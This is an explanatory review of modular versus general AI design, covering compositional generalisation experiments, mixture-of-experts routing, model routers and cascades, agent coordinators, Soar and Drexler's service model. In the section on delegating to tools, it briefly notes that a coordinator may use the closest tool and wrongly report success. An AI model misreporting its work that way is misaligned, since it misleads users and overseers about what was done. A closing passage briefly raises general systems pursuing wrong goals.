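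The proof assumes unlimited examples of each task and a student exactly the size of the teacher. In Schug and colleagues' experiments with limited data, modular students also did well on combinations of modules they had not seen in training. ANIL and MAML, two standard methods for adapting non-modular networks to new tasks, failed on these combinations. But when one module never appeared in training, the modular students did worse than ANIL and MAML because they had learned to rely on modules and one was missing.

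The modular students did badly when each training task used only one module, presumably because nothing made the modules compatible with one another. Specialists trained separately could likewise work perfectly alone but fail to work together. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the interface in advance, for example by making every module measure from the door. The students also got worse when a task combined more modules than any training task had, so training on pairs of modules may not prepare a system for long procedures.

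### Matching modules to the work

A module can learn the wrong function even if it appears in many training tasks. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that has to reach one of eight objects, which differ in size, shape and colour. The agent receives these three features and the object's position, which is unique to that object. It has to produce some turns that depend only on the features, and a memorised routine that is different for every object.

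The rule for the turns can be learned from three examples if they are independent, meaning that none of them repeats information in the others. Three objects chosen at random are independent 57% of the time, and four chosen at random include three independent ones 91% of the time. A network that instead relies on each object's position has to see all eight objects.

Jarvis and colleagues studied linear networks, whose output is always a weighted sum of the inputs, which makes them simple enough to calculate exactly. They prove that a single such network always mixes the two approaches, even though the general rule is available to it. Giving each type of output its own module reduces the mixing but doesn't end it. The network learns the pure rule only if one module receives just the three features and produces just the turns.

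They then tested image-recognition networks on pictures of three handwritten digits in a row. The networks had to name each digit and also pick one of 1,000 labels for the whole number. When one network did both jobs, learning the whole-number labels interfered with reading the digits, and the network did poorly on test pictures. A network with a separate half for each job read the digits in test pictures almost without error.

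Outside the laboratory, a module may learn something other than what its builders intended. Jarvis and colleagues imagine a module that is supposed to recognise red but is trained on pictures that often contain a Ferrari logo. The module may learn to recognise Ferraris instead, which would not help it find a red ball. Its builders might not notice the problem until the new task arrives, because the module works well on pictures of cars.

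A system can need far less training data when its modules match the structure of the task. Consider a task with six inputs that can each take ten values, which makes a million possible situations. A learner that treats each situation separately needs a million answers. If the correct answer is always a sum of six parts, each depending on one input, 60 numbers are enough, one for each value of each input. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for a simplified model of neural networks. In that model, the number of examples that a single network needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, while the number that a modular network needs doesn't depend on the number of dimensions if its modules match the task.

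Their experiments show a smaller advantage, because modular networks are hard to train. On a task made of sine waves, an ordinary modular network did worse than a network without modules. Boopathy and colleagues then added a preliminary step to search for the inputs each module should use, and this version did better than both. On a harder variant of the task, the average error was 1.30 for the network without modules, 0.56 for the ordinary modular network and 0.39 for the one with the extra step. With that step, a modular network could also classify several pictures at once in combinations it had never seen. But it still needed more data as the number of dimensions rose, contrary to the theory's prediction.

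### Leaving networks to form their own modules

Builders who don't know the future tasks often can't say what the right modules are, so they may hope that training will find them. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie trained about 20,000 models to see how often training does this (*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, 2022). The tasks used between 2 and 32 simple rules, such as different weighted sums of two numbers, and the model received a signal showing which rule applied.

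The researchers compared four designs: a single network, two modular networks that learned which module to use, and a modular network in which they assigned one module to each rule. Of the two that learned, one chose modules using all the available information and the other used only the signal. The network with assigned modules performed best most often, and its lead was largest when there were many rules. The two that learned which module to use generally beat the single network, but often by only a small margin. With just a few rules, the single network was sometimes better.

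The main problem was collapse, in which some modules do nothing while others handle several rules. Collapse got worse as the number of rules increased, which is when good specialisation would have helped most. Choosing modules from the signal alone reduced collapse but didn't prevent it. Mittal and colleagues suggest adding training methods that spread the work more evenly among modules, as the developers of some large models do.

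The experiments measure how well modules specialise more than how well they combine. The tests outside the training conditions used more extreme numbers and longer sequences, but no new rules. The results also date from 2022 and come from small models. But they show that giving a network separate modules doesn't ensure that it will use them separately.

### Composition without built-in modules

Since then, the case that composition requires a modular design has become much weaker. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), two of whom had worked on the 2023 study, tested ordinary networks without modules on the same sort of tasks. These networks could also handle new combinations if they were large enough and trained on enough different tasks.

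In one set of experiments, each task combined up to three of 16 modules. There are 560 ways to choose three, and each set can be mixed in different proportions. When the network received a description of the task in words, its predictions on new combinations accounted for almost all the variation in the correct answers (R² = 1.00). When it had to infer the task from examples, they still accounted for 97% (R² = 0.97).

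Redhardt and colleagues offer a reason why a larger network doesn't simply memorise more tasks. They prove that a network can represent the general solution, to any given accuracy, with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas the number needed to memorise every combination grows exponentially. When there are many modules, the general solution is therefore much simpler than memorising. Training often seems to favour simple solutions, though the proof doesn't guarantee that it will find this one.

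Design still affects how much data a system needs. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than the simplest networks to learn to combine parts. *Attention as a hypernetwork* reports a similar effect of scale on abstract reasoning puzzles, where transformers learned to handle new combinations as their size and training data increased. In the same paper, a small change to the transformer's attention mechanism, which relates pieces of the input to one another, improved this ability further.

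Making the networks larger didn't remove the requirements on the training data. They still failed when a module was missing from training, or when two groups of modules never appeared together. They also did noticeably worse when a few modules appeared only rarely, although making a few modules unusually common did no harm. A builder can therefore use a bigger network and more varied data instead of a modular design, but the data still has to include the twisting movement that opens the jar. If it contains very little twisting, a bigger network may not learn the movement well enough to reuse it.

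These tasks were artificial, and the researchers knew every module and controlled how often it appeared. Nobody has a complete list of the modules in real data, so it is hard to check whether a large model's training covers the parts that a new task will need. Redhardt and colleagues note that large models often still do worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, and that in many studies the gap didn't close as the models grew.

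They looked for a cause in four image generators, using prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes in a Hawaiian shirt. For each type of prompt, they measured how often the picture was right and how easily a simple program could read the requested parts from the model's internal activity. Pictures were right more often when the parts were easier to read, and this readability accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the model. If the melons aren't clearly represented in a generator's internal activity, the picture will presumably leave them out, though the correlation doesn't prove that this caused the failures.

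Results from 2026 are also mixed. Spoken coaching helped π0.7 a lot with the air fryer, so it probably already had most of the skills it needed and mainly had trouble finding the right way to combine them. But Claude Opus 5 scored lower than its predecessor on a less familiar combination of rules.

### Changing goals that share parts

Builders could also try to create conditions in which useful modules appear without anyone designing them. Kashtan and Alon reported in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) that changing goals can have this effect. They evolved electronic logic circuits, among other things, using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes many slightly altered copies of a design and keeps the ones that work best.

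With a fixed goal, the algorithm produced circuits that worked but had no clear parts. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations, with each new goal combining the same sub-goals in a different way. For instance, one goal might be to detect when inputs A and B differ *and* C and D differ, and the next might replace the "and" with "or". Both goals need a part that compares A with B and another that compares C with D, and only the final step changes.

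Under these conditions, modular circuits evolved. A circuit with separate comparison parts can switch goals by changing only the final step, while a tangled one may need changes throughout. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated switching leads evolution towards designs that are only a few changes away from a good solution to each goal, and that these designs tend to be modular.

Kashtan's doctoral thesis later described the same contrast in logic circuits, neural networks and simulated RNA molecules. With constant goals, evolution typically found highly efficient designs that weren't modular, so modularity may reduce efficiency when the task never changes. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied a version simple enough to solve mathematically. Changing goals again led to modular structure, and could also make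 evolution much faster than a constant goal did. These studies all come from the same research group, so they show that the effect extends to other systems but aren't independent replications.

Evidence from biology partly supports the idea that changing goals cause modularity. Bacteria that live in changing environments usually have more modular metabolic networks than those in stable ones. But the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body segments also form a distinct module, although the need for segments doesn't fluctuate, so changing goals can't be the only cause. Another possible cause is that connections take resources to build and maintain, which favours designs with few links between parts.

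Much as with the teacher and student networks, the lesson for builders is that training on tasks that keep recombining the same parts encourages a system to keep those parts separate and compatible. The circuits adapted quickly because each new goal reused old sub-goals. The experiments give no reason to expect a modular circuit to adapt quickly to a goal that includes a new sub-goal.

### Repeating one general module

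Some modular systems use many copies of a single module that can do any of the system's jobs, instead of a different module for each job. *The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) reviews such systems and connects them with the minicolumn hypothesis, which the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in the 1970s. According to this hypothesis, the outer part of the mammalian brain consists of many small, similar columns of neurons, which do different things mainly because they receive different inputs.

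In the AI version, every copy has the same weights. Nine separate modules with nine weights each would have 81 weights to train, while nine copies of one module have nine. Each copy receives its own part of the input, such as the signals from one leg of a robot. During training, the shared module has to work in every position, so it becomes general-purpose on a small scale.

Using copies of one module can help when a system's size or shape changes. Kvalsund and Lepperød describe work by Huang and colleagues in which copies of one small network controlled every limb of many simulated robots, including robots with bodies that weren't in the training set. Another system learned to coordinate 50 robot modules and then worked with 1,200 without a significant loss in performance. In some systems, when researchers shuffled the inputs, the copies took on one another's roles after a short delay.

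Adding more copies of a module doesn't necessarily make a system more capable. An image classifier trained with 225 copies behaved much the same with 676 and was no more accurate. This may be because it averaged the copies' answers, so a few copies with a good view of the image had little influence on the result.

Sharing weights also creates problems. Two identical modules with the same input and no memory or randomness give the same output, so the second adds nothing. If an engineer adjusts the shared module to improve how a robot's front legs work, its back legs may work less well. This is the negative transfer described in the previous section, but within a single module.

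Kvalsund and Lepperød point out that the evidence mostly concerns new versions of the task the module was trained on, and that it is unclear whether the benefit extends to other tasks. There is also little theory to explain when it should. They note that repeated generalist modules can fail to combine what they have learned, just as ordinary networks can. A walking robot that gains a fifth leg may need only another copy of its leg module, but more copies won't enable it to open a jar if the module has never learned to twist anything.

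## How modular systems decide which part does the work

Something in a modular system has to choose which module handles each input, whether the modules are all different or all alike. This can happen at three levels. Inside a neural network, a small router may choose among sub-networks for every piece of text. A separate router can choose one whole model for each request, and a coordinating model can divide a job among tools and other models. The choice matters for unfamiliar tasks because a system that has the right module still fails if it uses the wrong one.

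### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. In a mixture of experts, many of these layers contain a router and a set of sub-networks, the experts. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, sets out the usual procedure for each token:

1. The router combines the token's numbers with its own parameters to get a score for every expert.
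2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It converts these k scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results together.

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token, and k is 2, so only the first two process it. The first expert's weight is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and the second's is about 0.27. Real experts produce long lists of numbers, but if the first simply produced 10 and the second 4, the layer's output would be about 8.4. The next token may go to a different pair, and so may the same token in the next layer.

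The main attraction of using only a few experts at a time is that a model can store a great deal without doing much computing per token. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. The model still needs enough memory to hold every expert, since the next token might use any of them.

### Keeping all the experts busy

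An expert learns only from the tokens it receives. If a few experts do slightly better early in training, the router sends them more tokens, they improve further, and the rest learn almost nothing. Mittal and colleagues saw this collapse in their small modular networks. Heavily used experts may also receive more tokens than the hardware can process, and some systems skip the excess.

Developers usually prevent collapse by adding a penalty for uneven use during training. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) gives the standard form:

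penalty = N × Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one expert per token, the penalty is 1 if the router spreads tokens evenly and 4 if it sends them all to the same expert with probability 1. Another method gives each expert a bias that affects which experts the router chooses but isn't part of the training penalty. DeepSeek mainly uses this method and adds a small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

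The amount of text over which a developer measures balance affects whether experts can specialise. If the penalty applies to a small batch that contains only recipes, the router has to spread them across all the experts, so no expert can specialise in cooking. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove a version of this for a simplified router. To keep the load even, the router learns to ignore what the tokens in a batch have in common, which here is that they are about food.

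Measuring balance over a much larger and more varied batch avoids the problem. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) reports that this made training 5.8% slower but produced models that concentrated particular subjects on fewer experts. A compromise that added a very small penalty on small batches was 2.6% slower than the usual method and performed nearly as well.

A load-balancing penalty discourages the router from reserving an expert for a rare task. If a layer has 128 experts and uses eight per token, an even load gives each expert about 6% of tokens. If pharmacy questions make up 0.1% of all tokens, an expert that handled only those would receive less than a sixtieth of its even share, so the penalty pushes the router to send it other tokens too. Rare skills will therefore tend to share experts with common ones.

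Some models also have shared experts, which process every token without being selected by the router. They are meant to hold knowledge that all text requires, such as basic grammar, so that the other experts don't each have to learn it. DeepSeek's models use them, but Li notes that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B does not.

### What the experts learn

The sub-networks, or "experts", in a standard mixture-of-experts model can specialise in kinds of word rather than in subjects such as medicine or law. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained such a model with 128 experts per layer and grouped tokens by the experts that processed them. The groups corresponded to prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so almost any document used experts from across the network. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject such as physics, accuracy on that subject fell by about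 10 percentage points.

The choice of experts depends on context as well as the word itself. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday passage and a programming passage. In the first layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the word activated mostly the same experts in both passages, but the overlap shrank in later layers. DeepSeek's newest models go further in their first few layers, where a fixed formula assigns experts from the token's identity alone, regardless of the task.

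A few experts also receive much of the routing weight whatever the subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined three models on exam questions from 57 subjects, grouped into nine domains. In a sample of layers, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received 30% to 70% of the routing weight across these domains. Its members handled words such as "the", "which" and "suppose". Suppressing the committee in one layer of a small DeepSeek model reduced accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer.

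These results warrant caution for two reasons. The researchers didn't systematically compare suppressing these experts with suppressing others, so some of the damage might come from disrupting any busy part of the network. They also recorded routing at the last token of each question by default. Exam questions on different subjects may end similarly, which would make the experts look less specialised than they are.

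In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found that experts appeared to do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from examples of the text on which each had a strong effect, then tested the descriptions on new examples. They reject both the view that experts specialise in subjects and the view that they process particular words. The expert that closes LaTeX brackets, for example, works only on LaTeX but doesn't contain the model's knowledge of it.

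An expert can have many of these narrow jobs. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) broke the internal activity of two models into fine-grained features, such as a topic or a grammatical construction. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with one for an expert with a single coherent subject and about 17 for a random set of features. The researchers suggest that unrelated topics, such as recipes and contract law, can share an expert well because they seldom appear together, so the expert rarely has to handle both at once.

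The two findings may be compatible, because an expert could have one prominent job and many minor ones. Herbst and colleagues looked at the text on which an expert had the most effect, while Lasy and colleagues looked at what leads the router to choose an expert.

Subject specialisation is much easier to see in individual neurons than in whole experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked the neurons in six models by how much they contributed when the model read texts on mathematics, medicine, code and other subjects. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for different kinds. Each subject's neurons were spread unevenly over several experts that also served other subjects. Between 13% and 23% of experts held an unusually large number of a given subject's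 neurons, and the router tended to favour those experts for that subject.

*What Gets Activated* (2026) identifies experts associated with particular subjects and adjusts how much weight the router gives them. On mathematics, the model Mixtral scored 0.82 when the relevant experts had more weight and 0.78 when they had less. This small effect is what we would expect if most of the mathematics happens outside those experts.

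### Whether mixtures of experts concede the need for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues call networks that route inputs to subsets of their parameters a "technological acknowledgment" of the limits of generality. They are right that different inputs use different parts of such a network and that the design works well. In experiments by Wang, Bhagia and Min, a standard mixture-of-experts network, which routes inputs this way, scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while an ordinary network that did the same amount of computing per token scored 33.0%. But the mixture-of-experts network had about 14 times as many total parameters, so it may have scored higher because it was bigger.

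A fairer test would compare two mixtures of the same size, only one of which has experts organised by subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min's model, EMO, allows this comparison. During training, all the tokens in a document must use experts from the same pool, which can differ between documents. The experts form groups for subjects such as health or US politics, even though nobody labels the documents. With only a quarter of its experts, EMO loses about 1 point on a subject, compared with 10 for the mixture without subject groups.

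When all its experts were available, EMO scored slightly higher than the standard mixture on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) and slightly lower on the four other sets of tests. It should have been the better model if organisation by subject were what makes mixtures work. Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones might differ, but this evidence suggests that a network gains from having parts that do different things, and gains nothing further when those parts match subjects people would recognise. That conclusion is much weaker than the claim that builders should make a separate system for each task.

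The training of DeepSeek's newest models supports Goldfeder and colleagues more directly, because the company evidently found it worthwhile to specialise during training. It first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then trained a single model to imitate them all, so the model it released is still a generalist.

With EMO's subject groups, a household robot with little memory could carry only the experts it needs for cooking and cleaning. But its builders would have to choose in advance which tasks matter, and the robot would lack the experts it needed to deal with an unexpected problem such as a burst pipe.

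### Inputs that suit no expert

A standard mixture-of-experts layer can't indicate that none of its experts suits an input, because it always selects k of them and gives them weights that add up to 1. If the four scores in the earlier example were −8, −9, −10 and −11, the weights would still be 0.73 and 0.27, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

The router's probabilities may still help builders detect strange inputs. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave models passages with the words shuffled or reversed, the highest probability that the router gave to any expert fell. A builder could monitor for such a fall, but the layer itself processes the input as usual. Scrambled text is an easy case, and a well-written question about an unfamiliar machine might not lower the probability.

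In practice, an unfamiliar input goes to any shared experts, to the few experts that handle almost every input, and to whichever others score highest. This may be enough when the input combines familiar words and operations in a new way, but no choice of experts can supply a necessary operation that the network has never learned.

### Adding an expert later

When a new expert is added, the router has no way to score it, and the other experts haven't been trained to work with it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems in a system for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each organisation starts with the same public model and trains one new expert beside a frozen copy of the public expert. Because all the new experts are trained to work with the same public expert, they are also more compatible with one another.

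The organisation also produces the set of numbers that the router uses to score its expert, starting from the average representation of its own documents. These numbers are added to the router when the expert joins the combined model and deleted when it is removed. To be chosen, a new expert has to beat the public expert's score by a margin. If none does, the system defaults to the public expert, which is a crude way to handle inputs that suit none of the specialists.

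In a version with new experts for mathematics, code and educational text, the average test score rose from 36.9 for the public model to 46.7 for the combined one. When the researchers trained the experts without the frozen partner, the combined model scored only 38.8. This is a practical example of the problem Schug and colleagues identified, in which modules that work alone don't combine well. A conventional mixture trained on all the data at once, with about twice the computing, scored 51.5, so the separately trained version still performed worse.

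In a related update, Wang, Bhagia and Min trained 32 of EMO's experts further and put them back into the full model. This improved the full model, so part of a network can be replaced, but the full model did not do as well as the 32 experts on their own.

### Choosing among whole models

A router can also be separate from the models and send each request to one of them. It typically predicts how well each model would answer and what the answer would cost. Suppose a small model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly for 1 cent, while a large one has a 90% chance for 10 cents. Over ten such questions, the large model costs 90 cents more and gets one more right on average, so it is the better choice only if a correct answer is worth more than 90 cents.

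A cascade tries a small, cheap model first and then decides whether to use a large, expensive one. Suppose the small model answers 70% of questions correctly. The large model correctly answers 95% of those questions and 70% of the ones the small model gets wrong. A checker rejects 80% of the small model's wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of its right ones, so the cascade passes 31% of questions to the large model. The cascade costs an average of 4.1 cents per question and is about 86.5% accurate, compared with 10 cents and 87.5% for the large model alone.

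The saving depends heavily on the checker. If it rejected everything, the cascade would cost 11 cents per question, more than using the large model from the start. If it accepted everything, accuracy would fall to 70%. The checker also has to recognise wrong answers, which is easy when the answer is a program that has to pass tests and hard when it is a medical opinion.

The best-known trial of this approach began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router failed for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped using the router for free users, who then got the fast model unless they chose the slower one.

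The FlexOlmo experiments give a clearer measure of what routing errors cost. As a comparison, Shi and colleagues asked a language model to read each question and choose one of several separately trained models to answer it. They tried two language models in this role:

| System | Mathematics | Code | Average of eight test groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics model alone | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
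| Code model alone | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Router using OLMo | 41.5 | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| Router using Llama | 21.5 | 17.3 | 40.0 |
| FlexOlmo with extra router training | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |

Both routers scored lower on average than the mathematics model did when it was used for everything. The Llama router scored 21.5 on mathematics, although an available specialist scored 50.4, which suggests that the router sent most of those questions to other models. A router that always picked the best of the four separate models for each group of tests would have averaged about 46.4. Routing errors therefore eliminated more than half of the improvement that the specialists could have added to the public model.

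FlexOlmo slightly exceeded even that figure. It can combine several experts for every token and choose a different combination in each layer, so one bad choice matters less than it does for a router that picks a single model for the whole request. These are fairly weak models from 2025, and better language models should sort questions more accurately, but the example shows that good specialists aren't enough by themselves.

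### How routing errors raise the coverage threshold

The same problem affects the company with a set of specialists. If its router picks the right specialist for only 90% of covered tasks, the specialists need to cover about 92% of all tasks, instead of 82%, to beat the generalist. This calculation assumes that the wrong specialist scores 0.10 on a covered task, as it would on any other task outside its own. That may be too harsh, since a router is most likely to confuse specialists with similar jobs. A module for towels might make a passable attempt at a sheet. The last column of the table shows the coverage needed if the wrong specialist scores 0.50 on a covered task:

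| Routing accuracy | Coverage needed if the wrong specialist scores 0.10 | Coverage needed if it scores 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 82% |
| 95% | 87% | 85% |
| 90% | 92% | 87% |
| 85% | 97% | 89% |
| 80% | Impossible | 92% |

Adding specialists can make routing harder, because the router has more options to tell apart. Suppose a new specialist raises coverage from 90% to 92% but reduces routing accuracy from 92% to 90%. If the wrong specialist scores 0.10, the average score doesn't change, and the money spent on the new specialist might have been better spent on improving the router.

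When no specialist covers a task, a router that must choose one will probably pick the specialist for the most similar familiar task. A cascade has a small advantage here because it evaluates an attempted answer before selecting the next step, but its checker may be no better suited to the new task than the model was. Some designs avoid forcing a choice among specialists by sending unfamiliar inputs to a general model.

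Adding a whole model later leaves the existing models unchanged, but the router needs an update so that it picks the new model when that model is better. A router trained on past scores needs new scored examples, while one that uses descriptions of the models may need only a description of the new one.

### Delegating to tools and other agents

A coordinating model can divide a job among several modules. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the usual loop. The coordinator looks at the current situation, retrieves anything relevant from memory and proposes an action, such as searching a database or running a program. Other software checks the proposal, carries it out and records the result before the loop repeats. Unlike a router that acts once, the coordinator can change its plan when a step fails.

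Suppose an owner asks a robot's software to order more medication. The coordinator might use one tool to find the prescription, a second to check the pharmacy's stock and a third to place the order. Each tool has a fixed format for its inputs, so the software can reject an order with no dose before it reaches the pharmacy. Xu recommends stricter checks for actions that are hard to undo. The software can look up a prescription immediately, but it might need the owner's approval to pay for one.

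Xu also recommends separating planning from execution. A planner states the steps, the limits and the criteria for success, and an executor with narrower permissions carries out the steps. This gives a system some of the security advantages that El-Mhamdi and colleagues see in narrow modules, although the planner still needs a broad understanding of the job.

Using several agents saves time only if they can work on separate parts of the job at the same time. Suppose one agent needs 60 minutes to write a report with four equal parts. If the parts are independent, four agents can write them in 15 minutes. If the coordinator spends 3 minutes per agent on briefing and merging, the total is 27 minutes. But if each part depends on the one before, the agents have to take turns, and the report takes 72 minutes. Both cases involve 72 minutes of work, compared with 60 for a single agent, so the user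 pays for more computing even when the report arrives sooner.

The number of connections between agents can grow faster than the number of agents. Ten agents that all talk to one another have 45 connections, while ten that report only to a coordinator have ten. A coordinator keeps communication manageable, but every result then depends on how it interprets information and what it passes on.

Errors add up over a long job. If a coordinator picks the right tool 90% of the time and the right tool works 95% of the time, a step succeeds about 86% of the time. Five steps all succeed 46% of the time, assuming failures are independent. If a checker notices half the failures and the system retries those steps once, with the same chance of success, all five steps succeed about 65% of the time, so a modest check can help more than a somewhat better tool.

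Xu notes that the agents in a team can check one another's work, but that coordinating them is more complicated. Each agent might also assume that another has done the checking, so the work could go unchecked.

Divided responsibility could be a bigger problem for unfamiliar tasks. A builder can assign known risks to particular modules in advance, but no module is responsible for an unexpected risk. If one agent orders tablets and another manages the owner's diet, checking whether a new medicine reacts badly with grapefruit may be neither agent's job. A single agent could miss the reaction too, but it would at least have information about both the medicine and the diet.

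When no tool fits, a coordinator has more options than a router. It can ask the owner for clarification, try the job itself, or combine several tools in a new order. But it can also use the closest available tool and wrongly report success, so it must be able to recognise when the right tool is missing. This is why the coordinator is usually a large general-purpose model. A system with a hundred narrow tools may therefore still depend on general capability to decide what to do.

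### Where the capacity goes

The three levels also differ in how they spend computing power, both in training and afterwards:

| Level | In training | In use | Adding a module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in a network | Experts usually train together on roughly equal numbers of tokens | Usually the same number of experts for every token | New router scores and usually more training |
| Whole models | The builder sets a separate budget for each model | One model per request, or more in a cascade | The router has to learn when to use it |
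| Tools and agents | Several agents may share one trained model | As many steps as the coordinator takes | A description of the tool, and permission to use it |

A standard mixture of experts uses the same amount of computation for every token, whether it is the word "the" or part of a difficult proof. Li describes newer designs that vary the number of experts with the token, but these make response times harder to predict. Routers and cascades can use more computation on a difficult request if they identify it as difficult. A coordinator can search, test and revise for hours, which suits a task that nobody prepared for but may be expensive.

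A builder who trains separate models has to decide in advance how much training each subject gets, and a subject that nobody thought of gets none. In a mixture-of-experts model trained on varied text, even text on rare subjects helps train the experts that process it, although load balancing prevents those subjects from having experts to themselves.

Tools are the easiest modules to add, because a capable coordinator can often use one after reading its description. It may also be able to write software it lacks. Physical abilities can be harder to add. If a robot can't open a screw-top jar, a program to control the twist will help only if the robot's hand can grip the lid.

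## Placing general capability where unfamiliar problems arrive

A coordinator that uses narrow tools is a compromise between one general system and a set of specialised ones. The argument for such a compromise is that most of a system's work is familiar, and if specialists do that work better or more cheaply, only unfamiliar problems need general capability. A builder should therefore put the general part where unfamiliar problems enter the system, and assign recurring problems to specialists.

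This argument also assumes that something in the system can recognise an unfamiliar problem. Otherwise a specialist will attempt the problem, probably badly, and the general part will never receive it. Several published proposals resemble this argument, but they differ in what triggers the general part and what it does next.

### Soar's impasses and stored rules

Soar is a software framework for building AI agents, dating from 1982. A Soar agent uses rules to propose, compare and carry out actions, and it acts immediately when the rules give a clear answer. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains what happens when they don't.

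The agent reaches an impasse if no rule proposes an action, if the rules propose several actions but don't determine which is best, or if it has chosen an action but has no rule for carrying it out. It then sets up a separate workspace to reason about what is missing. Suppose a robot has to reach another room and has no rule for choosing among three doors. It can simulate going through each door, compare the results, and take the door that brings it closest to its destination.

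Soar can then store the result as a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces back through its reasoning to find which facts about the original situation the answer depended on. Those facts become the rule's conditions, and the answer becomes its action. The next time the robot is in the same position, it goes straight to the right door.

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) come close to stating this argument in *SOAR*. They describe "weak methods", general search strategies that need little knowledge of the task. In hill climbing, for example, an agent compares the available moves and takes the one that most improves its position. They hold that an agent needs weak methods whenever its knowledge runs out, and that it always lacks knowledge when it meets a new kind of problem. An agent also can't store a solution until it has a way to find one, so the general methods have to come first.

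They tested chunking on part of the work of R1, a program that configured computers for customers of Digital Equipment Corporation. The table shows how many decisions Soar needed for one order, depending on how many hand-written rules it had to guide its search:

| Hand-written search rules | Without learning | While learning | Same order again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 |
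| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 |

With no guidance or learning, the order took Soar 1,731 decisions, or about 29 minutes. When Soar repeated exactly the same order after storing 59 rules of its own, it needed only seven decisions, or roughly seven seconds. The fall from 1,731 to 485 decisions is more impressive, because it came from rules that Soar stored early in the order and reused later in it. Learning helped less with a different task, a sliding-tile puzzle, in which Soar examined 20 positions with no experience and 16 after learning from a puzzle with different starting and final positions.

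Soar can fail to recognise an unfamiliar problem because an impasse arises only when rules are missing or in conflict. A rule that wrongly applies to a new situation can prevent the impasse that would have revealed the problem. In 1987, Soar sometimes stored rules that were too general and couldn't recover from them. Laird reports that a newer version of chunking ensures that each rule is correct relative to the reasoning behind it. A rule can still be wrong if that reasoning was wrong or the world has since changed.

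### Developing new services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) places general capability in the process that develops AI services, such as translation or driving. In this account, general intelligence is the open-ended ability to develop new services. The development process works out what a client needs, then designs, trains and tests a service to provide it. No single service needs every ability, and a finished service may not be able to learn anything more.

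Drexler imagines all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks are close together. Each service covers part of the space like a tile, and broader services are larger tiles. A task that falls into a gap goes to a process that can learn to do it, which Drexler calls "a kind of backstop". This process covers a wide area, but is slow and expensive the first time someone uses it for a given task. Behind it is a broader and even more expensive layer of systems that do AI research, such as searching for new network designs and training methods.

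A system could match tasks with services by representing each task and each service as a long list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity between them. This is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones. A request to fold a pillowcase might score 0.9 with the towel service. If another request scores no more than 0.2 with any service, probably none of them covers it.

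The method works only if the numbers capture the differences that matter. If they describe little more than hand movements, pouring lemonade and pouring drain cleaner will look almost identical.

Drexler also argues for pooling experience from many copies of a system and training them centrally. Suppose 10,000 household robots will each meet the same 50 unfamiliar situations and need a remote human expert's help with each one. The experts will receive 500,000 requests if every robot learns alone, but only 50 if each solution reaches all the robots before another one needs it. In practice several robots may ask before an update arrives, but the reduction could still be very large. It doesn't extend to situations that only one household will ever face, or to emergencies that can't wait for a new service.

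Putting general capability in the part that builds all the others is also risky. *Is there a sound argument for generality in AI* objects that even if a general system could solve every narrower problem, people could be worse off with it than with several narrow systems if it pursued the wrong goals and they pursued the right ones. Drexler would divide development among separate systems, with some proposing designs and others criticising or testing them. But he accepts that advanced development services would also make dangerous general agents easier to build.

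### Small models for routine work

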